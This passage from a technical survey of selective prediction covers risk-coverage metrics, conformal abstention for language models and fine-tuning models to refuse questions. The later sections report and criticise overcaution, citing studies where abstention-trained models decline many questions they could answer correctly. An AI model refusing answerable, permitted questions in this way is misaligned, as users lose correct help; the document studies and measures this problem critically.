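We'll call the system with the ten predictions A. System B gets 80% of its predictions right, but its confidence score is uninformative. Its expected selective risk is 0.2 at every coverage, so the area under its risk-coverage curve is 0.20, almost the same as A's 0.19.

Which system is better for an owner depends on the error penalty λ on the points scale, assuming each owner uses the best threshold in hindsight. At λ = 1, B answers all ten questions and earns an expected 6 points, while A can earn at most 4. At λ = 9, A answers the three questions with its highest confidence scores and earns 3 points. B would lose 10 points by answering everything, so it should decline everything and earn 0. The systems earn the same score at λ = 2.5, which corresponds to an abstention threshold of 0.71. The areas don't show this crossover because they don't depend on λ.

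Franc and colleagues interpret AURC as the selective risk to expect if someone picks the target coverage uniformly at random. It therefore gives 10% coverage the same weight as 80%, which doesn't suit an owner who has reviewers for a fifth of the cases and needs the system to handle the rest. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) compares policies for deciding which cases to keep and reports that one that does best at 50–70% coverage can have a better area under the curve than another, yet miss more critical cases at 80%.

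AURC also gives every error the same weight. Suppose two medical systems produce the same sequence of right and wrong answers, but one misspells a drug's name where the other gives a dangerous dose. Their curves and areas are identical. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that systems with equal risk at every coverage can differ in cost-weighted usefulness, and that AURC can rank one system higher when the other has greater cost-weighted usefulness. Plotting the whole curve doesn't solve this, since the curve also counts every error as 1.

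### A different area

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that AURC puts too much weight on confident errors. An error counts in every selective risk from its own rank onwards, and the selective risks at early ranks average over very few cases. In the ten predictions, the error in fourth place contributes 0.11 of the total AURC of 0.19, more than the other three errors together. In first place it would contribute 0.29.

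As a result, a better ranking can have a worse area. Compare two orderings of six right and four wrong predictions:

- **Ordering X:** five right, four wrong, one right.
- **Ordering Y:** three right, one wrong, three right, three wrong.

X has the better (lower) AURC, 0.167 compared with 0.174 for Y, even though X has four pairs in which a wrong prediction comes before a right one and Y has only three.

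Traub and colleagues found a real case on the ten-class photographs that Geifman and El-Yaniv used. One system had a better AURC than another that was both more accurate and better at ranking its errors. A few confident failures, out of 446 in all, raised the better system's area. The photographs behind these failures were ambiguous or mislabeled, so AURC may partly measure mistakes in the test set.

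Their alternative replaces selective risk with the share of all cases that the system answers wrongly, the last column of the table. They call this the generalized risk, and the area under its curve the AUGRC. Averaging the column gives 0.14, compared with 0.10 for perfect ordering. Traub and colleagues also give a formula for a continuous curve:

AUGRC = (1 − q) · a · (1 − a) + ½ · (1 − a)²,

where a is accuracy and q is the share of right–wrong pairs in which the right prediction has the higher confidence. Here a = 0.6 and q = 20/24, so the formula gives 0.12, and 0.08 for perfect ordering. These values are lower because the continuous curve starts at zero coverage, while the table starts at 0.1. The gap between actual and perfect ordering is 0.04 by either method, or 0.01 for each of the four misordered pairs. Improving either accuracy or ranking, with the other held fixed, always improves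 the result.

The choice of area metric affects which methods look best. Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six data sets, and switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of them.

At coverage c, a system's points score averages c − (1 + λ)·E per question, where E is the generalized risk. Averaged over all coverages, this score depends on the system only through AUGRC. So AUGRC ranks systems correctly, whatever the error penalty, for an owner who picks the coverage at random, but an owner who knows the penalty would not do that. On the ten-cut-off average, system B has the better AUGRC, at 0.11 to A's 0.14, while A has a slightly better AURC. The right choice between them depends on whether λ is below or above 2.5. An owner who plans to have the system answer only its surest tenth of cases also has good reason to worry about confident errors, to which AUGRC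 gives little weight at such low coverage. AUGRC is the better default for comparing methods, but for a particular use, the score at the owner's own penalty is more informative than either area.

### Estimating the area from a sample

Published values of the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) are estimates because they come from finite test sets. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues derived the AURC for unlimited data in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2025). It equals the ordinary error rate with each error weighted by −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of cases with lower confidence. An error at the median confidence has a weight of 0.69, and one at the 99th percentile has 4.6. The weights average 1 over all cases, so an uninformative score gives an area equal to the error rate.

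The usual estimate replaces G with a case's rank in the sample. Zhou and colleagues show that this biases the weights, which tend to be too small for the most confident cases and too large for the less confident ones. The bias shrinks as the sample grows, and the estimate converges to the true area at a rate of √(ln n / n) or faster. At that rate, going from 100 test cases to 10,000 reduces the error about sevenfold, compared with tenfold for an ordinary average. A small difference in AURC on a few hundred questions may therefore be due to estimation error.

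Zhou and colleagues also tested SELE, a substitute for AURC that Franc and colleagues designed for training. SELE underestimated AURC, and doubling SELE usually gave an overestimate. In some tests, SELE's error grew with the sample size. The usual estimate of AURC is as easy to compute, since it only requires sorting the cases, so there is little reason to report SELE instead.

### When the data change

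The 2017 algorithm's guarantee applies only to the distribution from which the labelled sample was drawn. Suppose a system's answers are wrong 2% of the time on easy cases and 20% of the time on hard ones. If hard cases make up a tenth of its answers, selective risk is 3.8%, within a 5% limit. If that share rises to half, the risk is 11%, although neither the network nor the threshold has changed. Kamath and colleagues studied this problem in question answering.

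If only the mix of inputs has changed, the owner can weight each labelled case by how much more or less common such cases have become. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) extends a risk guarantee to new data this way, but notes that large weights may require a larger sample, since a few cases then have to stand for many. The owner can also set a separate threshold for each kind of case. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a study of laser-based object detection, points out that this gives each group its own guarantee, which becomes uninformative when the group has few labelled cases. These guarantees still hold if the proportions of the groups change, as long as the cases within each group stay the same.

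Priye and colleagues measured how much coverage a system loses when reweighting is used to correct for a change in the mix of requests. When requests outside the system's scope rose to 30% of traffic, the share of its answers that were right fell to 75.3%. Exact reweighting raised that share to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. Exact weights require knowledge of the new mix. Estimated weights kept more coverage than exact ones but led to more errors.

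Reweighting can't help if the inputs look the same but the right answers have changed, as when a company alters its refund policy and customers keep asking the same questions. The system's owner then needs new labels. In a mild case, Priye and colleagues used fresh labels to restore accuracy on answered cases to 91.3%, but coverage fell by about half. When the change was twice as large, the recalibrated system declined every case. Smaller changes were hard to detect in time. After 2,000 checks, their monitor had detected a 2.5% change only 11.3% of the time.

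## Putting a threshold on a language model's answers

Selective classification moved from photographs to text through reading comprehension, a task in which a model receives a passage and a question and picks a stretch of the passage as its answer. Since every possible answer is a stretch of the passage, the model can give each one a probability and use the highest as a confidence score. Kamath and colleagues used this task to study what happens when users ask questions unlike those in the training data.

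### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

BERT, an early language model, was trained on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Each test mixed 4,000 new SQuAD questions with 4,000 from one of five other data sets, which included questions about news stories and trivia questions paired with web pages. The model answered 81% of the SQuAD questions correctly, compared with 40% to 48% on four of the other sets and 18% on the fifth. A system that declined every unfamiliar question would therefore withhold many right answers.

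When familiar SQuAD questions are mixed with unfamiliar ones, the model's top probability is a poor indicator of whether its answer is right. At a top probability of 0.6, the model was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD questions but only about 45% of the time on unfamiliar ones. A threshold below 0.6 accepts these unreliable answers to unfamiliar questions, while a threshold above 0.6 withholds SQuAD answers that are mostly right. Recalibration can't help, because it gives answers with the same score the same new score. When all the questions were of one kind, the top probability worked about as well as the alternative that Kamath and colleagues proposed.

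Their alternative was a calibrator, a second model that predicts whether the first model's answer is right. It uses seven numbers: the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the first model's five highest probabilities. A random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees, uses these to estimate the probability that the answer is right, and the system applies its threshold to that estimate. The researchers trained the calibrator on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 from an unfamiliar data set. They always tested it on a different unfamiliar set, since developers can't foresee everything users will ask. They averaged the results over all 20 ways of choosing one unfamiliar set for training and another for testing.

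| Confidence score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Top probability, with the unfamiliar questions added to BERT's own training | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and unfamiliar questions | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Average probability over 30 runs with random parts of the network switched off | 57.5% | 29.6% |
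| Calibrator trained on both, with features from those 30 runs | 60.0% | 35.0% |
| Perfect ordering | 74.9% | 66.6% |

BERT got about 60% of the mixed questions right. A perfect confidence score, which ranks every right answer above every wrong one, would let the system answer 75 of every 100 questions at 80% accuracy, with 60 right and 15 wrong. The basic calibrator closed less than a third of the gap between using the top probability as the score and this ideal. Running the network 30 times helped more but took 30 times as much computation.

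Much of the calibrator's advantage came from using passage length as a feature. Without it, coverage at 80% accuracy fell from 56.1% to 51.7%. Long passages contain more candidate answers, but passage length also differs between data sets, so it partly reveals which data set a question came from, and that information may not help on other data sets. If developers can get samples of the questions users will ask, training the answering model on them and thresholding its top probability works better than using a calibrator.

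Kamath and colleagues also read 100 confident errors on trivia questions, from tests in which the calibrator had trained on news questions. In 62 of them, the model had given a valid alternative answer or a slightly different stretch of text from the reference. Automatic marking counted these as wrong, so the measured selective risk was too high.

### When the model writes its own answer

When an answer can be worded in many ways, the model's probability is divided among the wordings. Suppose a model gives probability 0.4 to "Paris", 0.3 to "It's Paris", 0.2 to "The capital is Paris" and 0.1 to "Lyon". The most likely wording has a probability of only 0.4, but the three that mean Paris add up to 0.9. A useful score has to combine these probabilities, which requires a way to tell that the wordings mean the same thing.

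Marking needs a similar judgement. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, checked several automatic markers by hand. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers, comparing the words in the response with those in the reference made no mistakes in 100 cases. They also tried Temporal Sequences, a set of puzzles about when a person could have gone somewhere. For one puzzle, the reference answer was "1pm to 4pm", but the model wrote a paragraph that went through the person's whole day. Of 100 responses on this set, a standard measure of word overlap was wrong on 45, and the share of reference words found in the response was wrong on 13. Asking a language model to rate the similarity from 0 to 10, and accepting ratings of 7 or more, was wrong on 4.

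### Where the score comes from

A language model offers four main sources for a confidence score.

Token probability is the confidence score that takes the least computation. The score can be the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, but this product shrinks as the answer gets longer. Five tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.59, and fifty give 0.005. Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities removes this penalty on length, but a doubtful name may then have little effect on the score if the answer also contains many words that are easy to predict.

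The score can also come from the model's judgement of its own answer. The developer shows the model the question and its answer, asks whether the answer is true, and uses the probability of the reply "True" as the score. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares this self-checking with average token probability for Qwen-7B, a small open model. On school science questions, self-checking cut the error rate at 80% coverage from 36.9% to 27.1%. On questions that invite common misconceptions, it cut the rate from 44.4% to 39.5%, but the sum of the token log-probabilities did better, at 37.5%.

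To measure agreement among samples, the system asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the answers. If eight of ten samples agree with the answer the system would give, the score is 0.8. A variant called semantic entropy groups the samples by meaning and calculates −Σ p·ln p, where p is each group's share of the samples. The result is 0 when all the samples agree and 0.50 when they split eight to two. The system declines to answer when this value is high. Neither method can detect a false answer that the model gives every time.

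The fourth source is a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal states, which are the long lists of numbers the network computes as it generates an answer. The developer records these states for answers already marked right or wrong and trains the classifier to predict the mark. The classifier's output is the score. A probe requires marked answers and access to the model's internals, and the developer has to retrain it when the model changes.

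The choice of score greatly affects how many of the withheld answers are wrong. Zhang and colleagues compared scores at the same coverage, using three models and three sets of factual questions. On average, 59% of the answers withheld using token probability were wrong, compared with 85% for semantic entropy. The benefit of a good score also depends on the questions. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) measures average accuracy as a system withholds more of its answers. On TriviaQA, withholding at random gave 86.5%, the best uncertainty score 92.3% and perfect ordering 96.3%. On SimpleQA, a harder set of short factual questions, the figures were 62.6%, 64.7% and 72.8%. The best score achieved more than half of the possible gain over random withholding on TriviaQA, but only about a fifth on SimpleQA.

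### Conformal abstention

The owner still has to choose a threshold. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues did so with conformal risk control, a method that uses a sample of marked cases to limit the average error on future ones. Their procedure for a Gemini Pro model was as follows:

1. Collect n calibration questions with known answers.
2. Have the model write one main answer to each question, choosing the likeliest token at every step, and ten more answers with some randomness.
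3. Show the model the main answer and the ten others and ask how many of the ten mean the same. Multiply each possible count by the probability the model gives it and add the results. If the model gives 0.7 to "8" and 0.3 to "9", the score is 8.3.
4. Mark each main answer right or wrong against the reference.
5. For each possible threshold, count the wrong answers that would get through, k. Choose the lowest threshold for which (k + 1)/(n + 1) is no greater than the limit α.
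6. Answer a new question only if its score reaches that threshold.

With 99 calibration questions and a limit of 5%, the threshold may let through up to four errors, since (4 + 1)/100 = 0.05. With fewer than 19 questions, the same formula gives more than 5% even with no errors, so the system has to decline every question. This happened in the experiments with 10 and 15 calibration questions.

The extra 1 counts the new question in advance as an error that gets through. The guarantee assumes that the calibration questions and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, as it is for independent draws from one source. The new question is then equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its chance of being among the errors is at most α. The proof also assumes that raising the threshold never increases the number of errors.

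Selective risk doesn't meet that last condition, because it can go up when the system withholds right answers. Conformal abstention therefore limits the generalized risk, the share of all questions that the system answers wrongly, whereas the 2017 guarantee of Geifman and El-Yaniv limits selective risk. The limit holds on average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold whose risk exceeds it. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested stricter versions that hold with 95% probability, and with enough calibration questions the best of these gave almost the same results.

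On Temporal Sequences, with a 5% limit and 3,200 calibration questions, the model declined 33% of questions and answered 3.5% wrongly when using the agreement score. With token probability, it answered a similar share wrongly (3.8%) but declined 61%. Agreement had this advantage because the answers were long. On TriviaQA, with a 10% limit and 800 calibration questions, the model declined fewer questions with token probability than with agreement (54% against 65%) and made slightly fewer errors.

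The TriviaQA results show that a system can keep wrong answers to a small share of all questions and still be wrong on many of the questions it answers. With the agreement score, wrong answers made up 7.1% of all questions, within the 10% limit. But the system answered only 35% of the questions, so about 20% of its answers were wrong. With a looser limit of 20%, it answered 88% of the questions and got about 16% of those wrong. The tighter limit reduced errors because the system answered fewer questions, not because its answers were more reliable. The test set had only 200 questions, so the rise from 16% to 20% may be due to chance.

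A simpler score, which compares the main answer with each of the ten samples separately and counts the matches, did worse. At the 10% limit it made the system decline every TriviaQA question, because even requiring all ten samples to match would have let through wrong answers to at least a tenth of the calibration questions. The model therefore repeated many of its errors in all ten samples, and no threshold on this score could reject those errors without rejecting every answer.

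Errors in marking the answers also weaken the guarantee. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues checked 100 Temporal Sequences responses by hand and calculated from them that the true error rate might exceed the measured one by up to 5 percentage points on average. A 5% limit on measured errors therefore guarantees only that true errors stay below about 10%.

Withholding a long answer because of one doubtful detail is wasteful. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) applies a similar calibration to individual claims and makes the doubtful ones less specific. Averaged over many runs, the measured risk was close to the target.

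Choosing the threshold on the test questions can also make a language model look better than it is. In *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026), a model called Kev-9B appeared to reach 12% coverage at 5% risk when the researchers chose the threshold this way. Its coverage was 2% when they set the threshold on separate data.

### Curves for recent models

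A confidence score can also come from outside the language model. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) built a system for scientific claims and questions. A language model first splits the input into conditions that must hold. A separate, smaller model then estimates how strongly each sentence of the evidence supports or contradicts each condition. Fixed rules turn these estimates into a verdict. The confidence score is the largest difference between support and contradiction for any critical condition.

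Researchers drew risk-coverage curves for six language models on PubMedQA, a set of questions to be answered yes, no or maybe from a medical paper's abstract.

| Language model | Error rate at full coverage | At 90% coverage | At 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-large | 44.0% | 45.1% | 46.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.5% | 54.2% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 56.0% | 57.5% | 59.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 60.0% | 63.3% | 61.9% |
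| Mistral-large | 62.5% | 65.1% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.0% | 67.5% | 65.6% |

Abdaljalil and colleagues conclude that abstaining often halves the error rate. On PubMedQA, however, the least confident fifth of answers were right more often than the rest for all six models, so withholding them raised the error rate. Any halving there could only have happened at coverage below 80%.

The curves also show little about the language models themselves. Skipping the splitting step, which was the main use of GPT-5.2, raised accuracy from 35% to 55%, and it was the same with Mistral-large. The results on a second test set, SciFact, are even harder to interpret. A version that ignored the evidence and always gave a default label scored 100% there, so every claim in the sample seems to have had the same label.

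Cacioli (2026), in *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, tested models' judgements of their own answers instead. Twenty models answered 524 questions and reported whether they would keep or withdraw each answer and whether they would bet on it. Together, the two replies give a four-level score. For Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, accuracy rose from 92.7% at full coverage to 98.7% at 30% coverage, which is about two errors in 157 answers. For GPT-5.4, it rose from 92.4% to 96.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 97% of its answers, and these were no more accurate than the few it withdrew, so its accuracy stayed flat as coverage fell.

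DeepSeek-R1 usually gave its wrong answers higher scores than its right ones. Its accuracy was 85.3% at full coverage but 11.3% on the tenth of answers with the highest scores. It withdrew most of its answers, and 98.6% of the withdrawn ones were right. The score is still informative, because reversing it would rank a right answer above a wrong one about 97% of the time. The model may have misread the instruction. An owner would discover the reversal only by checking the score against marked answers before using it.

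The problem that Kamath and colleagues found with unfamiliar questions persists in newer models, partly as a difference between languages. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) plots separate curves by language for gpt-6-luna, a GPT-6 model, on a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another. At 50% coverage, the error rate was 8% in English and 29% in Urdu, and it was reliably higher than in English for 13 of the 14 other languages. No language reached a 5% error rate at any threshold. The gap was much smaller on short requests like those people make to a voice assistant, with error rates at 50% coverage of 0% in English and at most 9% in other languages. If the model's owner sets coverage at 50% for every language on the harder task, the share of answers that are wrong is more than three times as high for Urdu speakers as for English speakers. Holding every language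 to the same error rate instead means answering Urdu speakers less often.

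## Fine-tuning a model on its own ignorance

The simplest way to train a model to abstain is supervised fine-tuning on examples that include refusals. Each model has different gaps in its knowledge, so developers first have to find out which questions their own model gets wrong. Zhang and colleagues named this approach refusal-aware instruction tuning in 2023 and called their version R-Tuning.

### R-Tuning step by step

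The method starts from a pretrained model and a set of training questions with known answers.

1. Ask the model each question once.
2. Compare its answer with the reference answer. Questions it got right go into a "certain" set and the rest into an "uncertain" set.
3. Turn each question into a training example that contains the question, the reference answer and a fixed follow-up: "Are you sure you accurately answered the question based on your internal knowledge?" The example ends with "I am sure" for the certain set and "I am unsure" for the uncertain set.
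4. Fine-tune the model to produce the answer and the closing words.

When a user asks a question, the model writes its answer, the system adds the follow-up, and the model completes the sentence "I am".

Another version, R-Tuning-R, replaces the reference answer to each question the model got wrong with one of 16 expressions of ignorance, such as "It is not known". For example, one question in the experiments asks where the tennis player Blaine Willenborg was born, and the reference answer is Miami. If the model got this wrong, the main version would keep "Miami" and add "I am unsure", while R-Tuning-R would replace "Miami" with an expression of ignorance.

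Only R-Tuning-R fully trains the model to abstain. The main version of R-Tuning is closer to selective answering, because the model always answers and then gives a judgement of its answer that can be used as a confidence score. The main version also trains on every reference answer, whereas R-Tuning-R discards those for questions the model got wrong.

### What the tests showed

Zhang and colleagues tested three models with 3 to 13 billion parameters on ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, and MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. They trained the models on half of the topics in each set and tested them on both halves. The results below are for R-Tuning-R with the largest model, LLaMA-13B. The last column shows results for the same model after ordinary fine-tuning, when it answered every question.

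| Test | Coverage | Accuracy on answered questions | Accuracy of the ordinary model on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, familiar topics | 44.0% | 87.1% | 66.5% |
| ParaRel, new topics | 30.2% | 76.1% | 41.8% |
| MMLU, familiar topics | 42.5% | 57.5% | 43.0% |
| MMLU, new topics | 48.3% | 67.3% | 51.2% |

Out of every 100 ParaRel questions on familiar topics, R-Tuning-R gives about 38 right answers and 6 wrong ones, while ordinary fine-tuning gives 67 right and 33 wrong. R-Tuning-R avoids about 28 errors but loses about 28 right answers, so it scores higher only if the error penalty λ is above 1. On new topics, it scores higher at any penalty above about 0.4. The two models answer different shares of the questions, so the ordinary model might do as well if it abstained whenever its confidence fell below a threshold.

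On MMLU, the smallest model answered only 6% of the questions on familiar topics and got 22% of those right, when guessing would get 25%. Before training, this model did no better than guessing. Questions were sorted by a single attempt, which can't distinguish knowledge from luck, so the model's "certain" set consisted largely of lucky guesses.

The researchers scored the main version with average precision (AP), a metric borrowed from object detection. They rank the answers by confidence, calculate the share of accepted answers that are right at each cut-off, and average these shares over the positions of the right answers. Each share is 1 minus the selective risk, so AP is closely related to the area under the risk-coverage curve. The earlier system with ten predictions would score 0.90. A model that ranks all its right answers above its wrong ones scores 1 whether it can answer six questions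 in ten or all ten, so a high AP doesn't mean that the model knows much.

R-Tuning raised LLaMA-13B's average precision (AP) on new ParaRel topics from 64.1% to 77.3%. It made almost no difference on familiar topics (94.0% and 94.4%), and it lowered LLaMA-7B's AP on new topics from 78.1% to 74.6%.

R-Tuning also did well on questions that have no answer, such as why mice can catch cats. After R-Tuning, LLaMA-13B declined at least 95% of the questions in each of three such sets, while the pretrained model declined at most 28% even though its prompt allowed it to. But a model that declined everything would score 100% on this test. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) therefore averages the share of unanswerable questions that a model declines and the share of answerable ones that it attempts, so that declining everything scores 50%. In that comparison, models trained with R-Tuning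 also declined a very high share of the answerable questions.

### The threshold inside the training labels

Asking a model each question several times measures its knowledge more finely than a single attempt, but researchers then have to decide how many right answers count as knowing. *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) sampled ten answers to each question and treated the question as known if at least one was right. Cheng and colleagues, who called their training set the "Idk" dataset, required all ten to be right. If a model gets a question right five times in ten, it is trained to answer under the first rule and to decline under the second.

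This cutoff acts as an abstention threshold, and whoever builds the data chooses it before training. Accepting one right answer in ten puts the threshold t at 0.1 or lower, which implies an error penalty of at most 1/9. Requiring ten out of ten puts t above 0.9 and the penalty above 9. The two groups therefore trained their models for very different penalties, though neither derived its cutoff from one.

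The rules correspond only roughly to t. With only ten samples, a question the model gets right 95% of the time still fails the ten-out-of-ten rule about 40% of the time, and a question it gets right 5% of the time passes the one-in-ten rule just as often. Both groups also sampled answers with some randomness but tested the model on its most likely wording. A model that is right in six random samples out of ten may be right every time it uses its most likely wording, so the share of right samples isn't the chance that the answer it gives in testing is right.

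Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on trivia questions labelled by the strict rule. On the test set, 28.6% of its responses were correct answers, 46.2% were warranted refusals, 19.2% were needless refusals and 6.0% were wrong answers. The original model had answered 45.05% of the questions correctly in all ten samples, so the fine-tuned model refused 43% of the questions that the original reliably answered correctly.

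With the lenient rule, Yang and colleagues had the opposite problem. Their 13-billion-parameter model declined only 9.9% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, but of the questions it failed to answer correctly both before and after training, it declined just 47.7% and answered the rest wrongly. Raising the cutoff increased both kinds of refusal. Cheng and colleagues also got fewer right answers and more warranted refusals with a higher cutoff. The combined share of the two rose, but a stricter rule also classes more refusals as warranted, so the scoring may explain part of the rise.

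Coverage depends on the proportion of refusals in the training examples as well as on the cutoff. Cheng and colleagues found that a model declines more often when that proportion is higher. Yang and colleagues used equal numbers of known and unknown questions, while a later study used four refusals for every answer. Two developers with the same cutoff could therefore produce models with quite different coverage.

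Yang and colleagues also tried a version without a fixed cutoff, in which each of the ten samples became a training example, with wrong answers replaced by refusals. A question with seven right samples therefore appeared seven times with an answer and three times with a refusal. The trained model declined 67.7% of the questions that it couldn't answer correctly before or after training, but also 15.9% of those it had previously got right. A model that learned these proportions exactly would decline with probability 1 − p, where p is the share of right samples. It would be more likely to refuse than answer whenever p was below 0.5, a much higher threshold than one in ten.

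A developer can also let the user choose the cutoff. Cheng and colleagues combined ten training sets, each built with a different cutoff, with an eleventh in which every response was a refusal. They put a number in front of each question to indicate its cutoff. After training, the user can change the number in the prompt to make the model answer more or less often, a control that most models trained to abstain lack. At each cutoff, the combined model's shares of right answers and warranted refusals were similar to those of a model trained for that cutoff alone, and the sum of the two shares was always slightly higher.

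Another of their methods, direct preference optimisation, trains on pairs of responses. Each pair ranks a right answer above "I don't know" for a known question, or "I don't know" above a wrong answer for an unknown one. This directly penalises needless refusals. Right answers rose from 28.6% to 39.3% of all responses, while warranted refusals fell from 46.2% to 38.6%.

These researchers set abstention thresholds without drawing on the existing theory. Neither the R-Tuning paper nor those by Yang, Cheng and their colleagues cite Chow or the later work on selective classification. The closest reference in the R-Tuning paper is to work on calibration. Yang and colleagues cite a paper on selectively answering ambiguous questions, but only to explain ambiguity.

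### Whether the model learns its own gaps

A model trained this way might learn to recognise questions that are hard for any model rather than the gaps in its own knowledge. Zhang and colleagues found some sign of this when they gave their sorted questions to a different model, GPT-3.5. Its answers usually varied more on the "uncertain" questions, which suggests many of these were harder in general.

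Cheng and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-chat on labels made for two other models. Needless refusals rose from 19.2% of responses to 27.7% with one set of labels and 36.4% with the other. Labels made for the model itself were clearly better, but the other models' labels also contained more refusals, which could account for some of the increase.

The skill carries over to some new questions. Yang and colleagues asked their models who wrote each of 1,000 scientific papers published in 2023, which the models couldn't have known. The model trained with the one-in-ten rule declined 34% of these questions. A version that also learned to state its confidence as a percentage declined 87%.

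Yang and colleagues also tested their models on 1,000 easy questions that the original model had answered correctly. After ordinary fine-tuning, which included answers the model didn't know, accuracy on these questions fell to 87.7%. The models trained to decline scored about 96%. This supports R-Tuning's explanation that hallucination comes partly from training a model to give answers it doesn't know.

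The skill carried over poorly to multiple-choice questions. The model trained on all ten samples declined only 9.5% of the MMLU questions that it couldn't answer correctly before or after training. Adding 284 MMLU examples to the 8,000 trivia questions raised this to 79%. But the model then declined 45% of the questions it had previously got right, and its accuracy fell from 49.9% to 33.7%.

### Conflicting labels and over-refusal

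In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) trace over-refusal to two faults in the training labels. They cite Cheng's results as a fall in accuracy from 45.05% to 28.57%, but the first figure is the share of questions that the original model got right in all ten samples. Its ordinary accuracy was probably higher (the same model got 54% right in Zhu's own test), so the loss may have been larger than the one they cite.

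The first fault, static conflict, arises when two similar questions have opposite labels. A model might correctly name the capital of one Swiss canton but not that of its neighbour. The network represents the two questions almost identically, yet one example trains the model to answer and the other to decline. The model can then learn to decline both. Zhu and colleagues compared the network's representations of the training questions and found many such pairs.

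Dynamic conflict arises because fine-tuning changes what the model can answer. A question that it got wrong before training may become answerable partway through, but the example still trains it to decline. To measure this, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model on questions it already answered well, then tested it again. On MMLU, they measured performance as the probability of the right option, and it improved on 69% of the questions on which the model had started below 0.5. On the trivia set, the figure was only 12% with the same number of training examples. Even a tiny rise in probability counted as an improvement on MMLU, so the 69% may exaggerate how many labels were out of date.

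Their remedy, CRaFT, changes how developers choose the examples:

1. Measure how often the model is right on each question and how certain it is. For trivia questions, certainty is the average similarity between ten sampled answers.
2. Fine-tune a copy on well-known questions and measure again.
3. Discard the unknown questions on which the copy did no worse than the original, since the model may be learning to answer them.
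4. From the rest, keep the known questions with the highest certainty and the unknown questions with the lowest.
5. Relabel the unknown questions "I don't know" and fine-tune the original model on the result.

Certainty helps because it tends to be similar for similar questions, while correctness can change abruptly between them. Selecting by certainty therefore gives fewer similar questions opposite labels. However, the questions that the model gets confidently wrong are the last to receive a refusal label, and users are least likely to suspect those errors.

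The table shows the results for LLaMA3-8B-Instruct as percentages of all questions. "Correctness labels" means sorting the questions only by whether the model was right.

| Test | Method | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Original model | 66.8 | 33.1 | 0.1 |
| MMLU | Instruction to admit ignorance, no training | 50.0 | 17.0 | 33.0 |
| MMLU | Correctness labels | 63.9 | 21.6 | 14.5 |
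| MMLU | CRaFT | 53.3 | 9.6 | 37.1 |
| TriviaQA | Original model | 66.8 | 33.2 | 0.0 |
| TriviaQA | Instruction to admit ignorance, no training | 53.9 | 20.8 | 25.3 |
| TriviaQA | Correctness labels | 45.4 | 13.2 | 41.4 |
| TriviaQA | CRaFT | 43.5 | 10.9 | 45.6 |

Zhu and colleagues designed CRaFT to reduce over-refusal, but on both tests the model trained with it declined more questions and gave fewer right answers than the one trained on correctness labels. On MMLU, it gave 12.0 points fewer wrong answers and 10.6 points fewer right ones, so it scores higher when λ is above about 0.9. Its extra refusals were better than random, since declining the same number of questions at random would have removed about 6 points of errors and 17 points of right answers.

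Zhu and colleagues rank the methods by a score of their own, which they derive from the area of a triangle. Written out, it is

score = right − wrong · (original right / original wrong).

This is the ordinary points score with λ set to the original model's ratio of right to wrong answers, though the paper doesn't cite the reject-option literature either. For LLaMA3-8B on MMLU, λ is 2.0, and CRaFT scored 34.0, compared with 20.4 for correctness labels. The formula makes the penalty λ higher when the original model is more accurate, regardless of how much an error harms the user. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries that the researchers didn't use in training, λ is 0.7. CRaFT scored 0.4 there, while the original model scored 5.0 when simply prompted to admit ignorance.

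### Prompts, documents and safety training

Zhu and colleagues kept that instruction in the prompt when they trained and tested their models, so their results combine the effects of training and prompting. On TriviaQA, the instruction alone cut wrong answers from 33.2% to 20.8%, and training with correctness labels cut them further to 13.2%, so more than half of the reduction required no training. Yang and colleagues also kept permission to decline in their prompt, so neither result shows how often the trained model would decline a question asked without such a prompt. Cheng and colleagues avoided this problem by fine-tuning on the questions alone.

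Many systems search for documents and add them to the prompt before the model answers. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the search returns nothing useful. They compared the original Qwen-2.5-7B with one model trained by R-Tuning and another trained on questions accompanied by irrelevant documents. In the second kind of training, the target response was still the answer if the model knew it and a refusal if it didn't. The table gives the share of questions each model declined among those it should have been able to answer without documents.

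| Documents in the prompt | Original model | R-Tuning | Trained with irrelevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 10.5% | 3.9% |
| Ten irrelevant | 35.5% | 67.8% | 27.0% |
| One useful, nine irrelevant | 0% | 6.6% | 17.1% |

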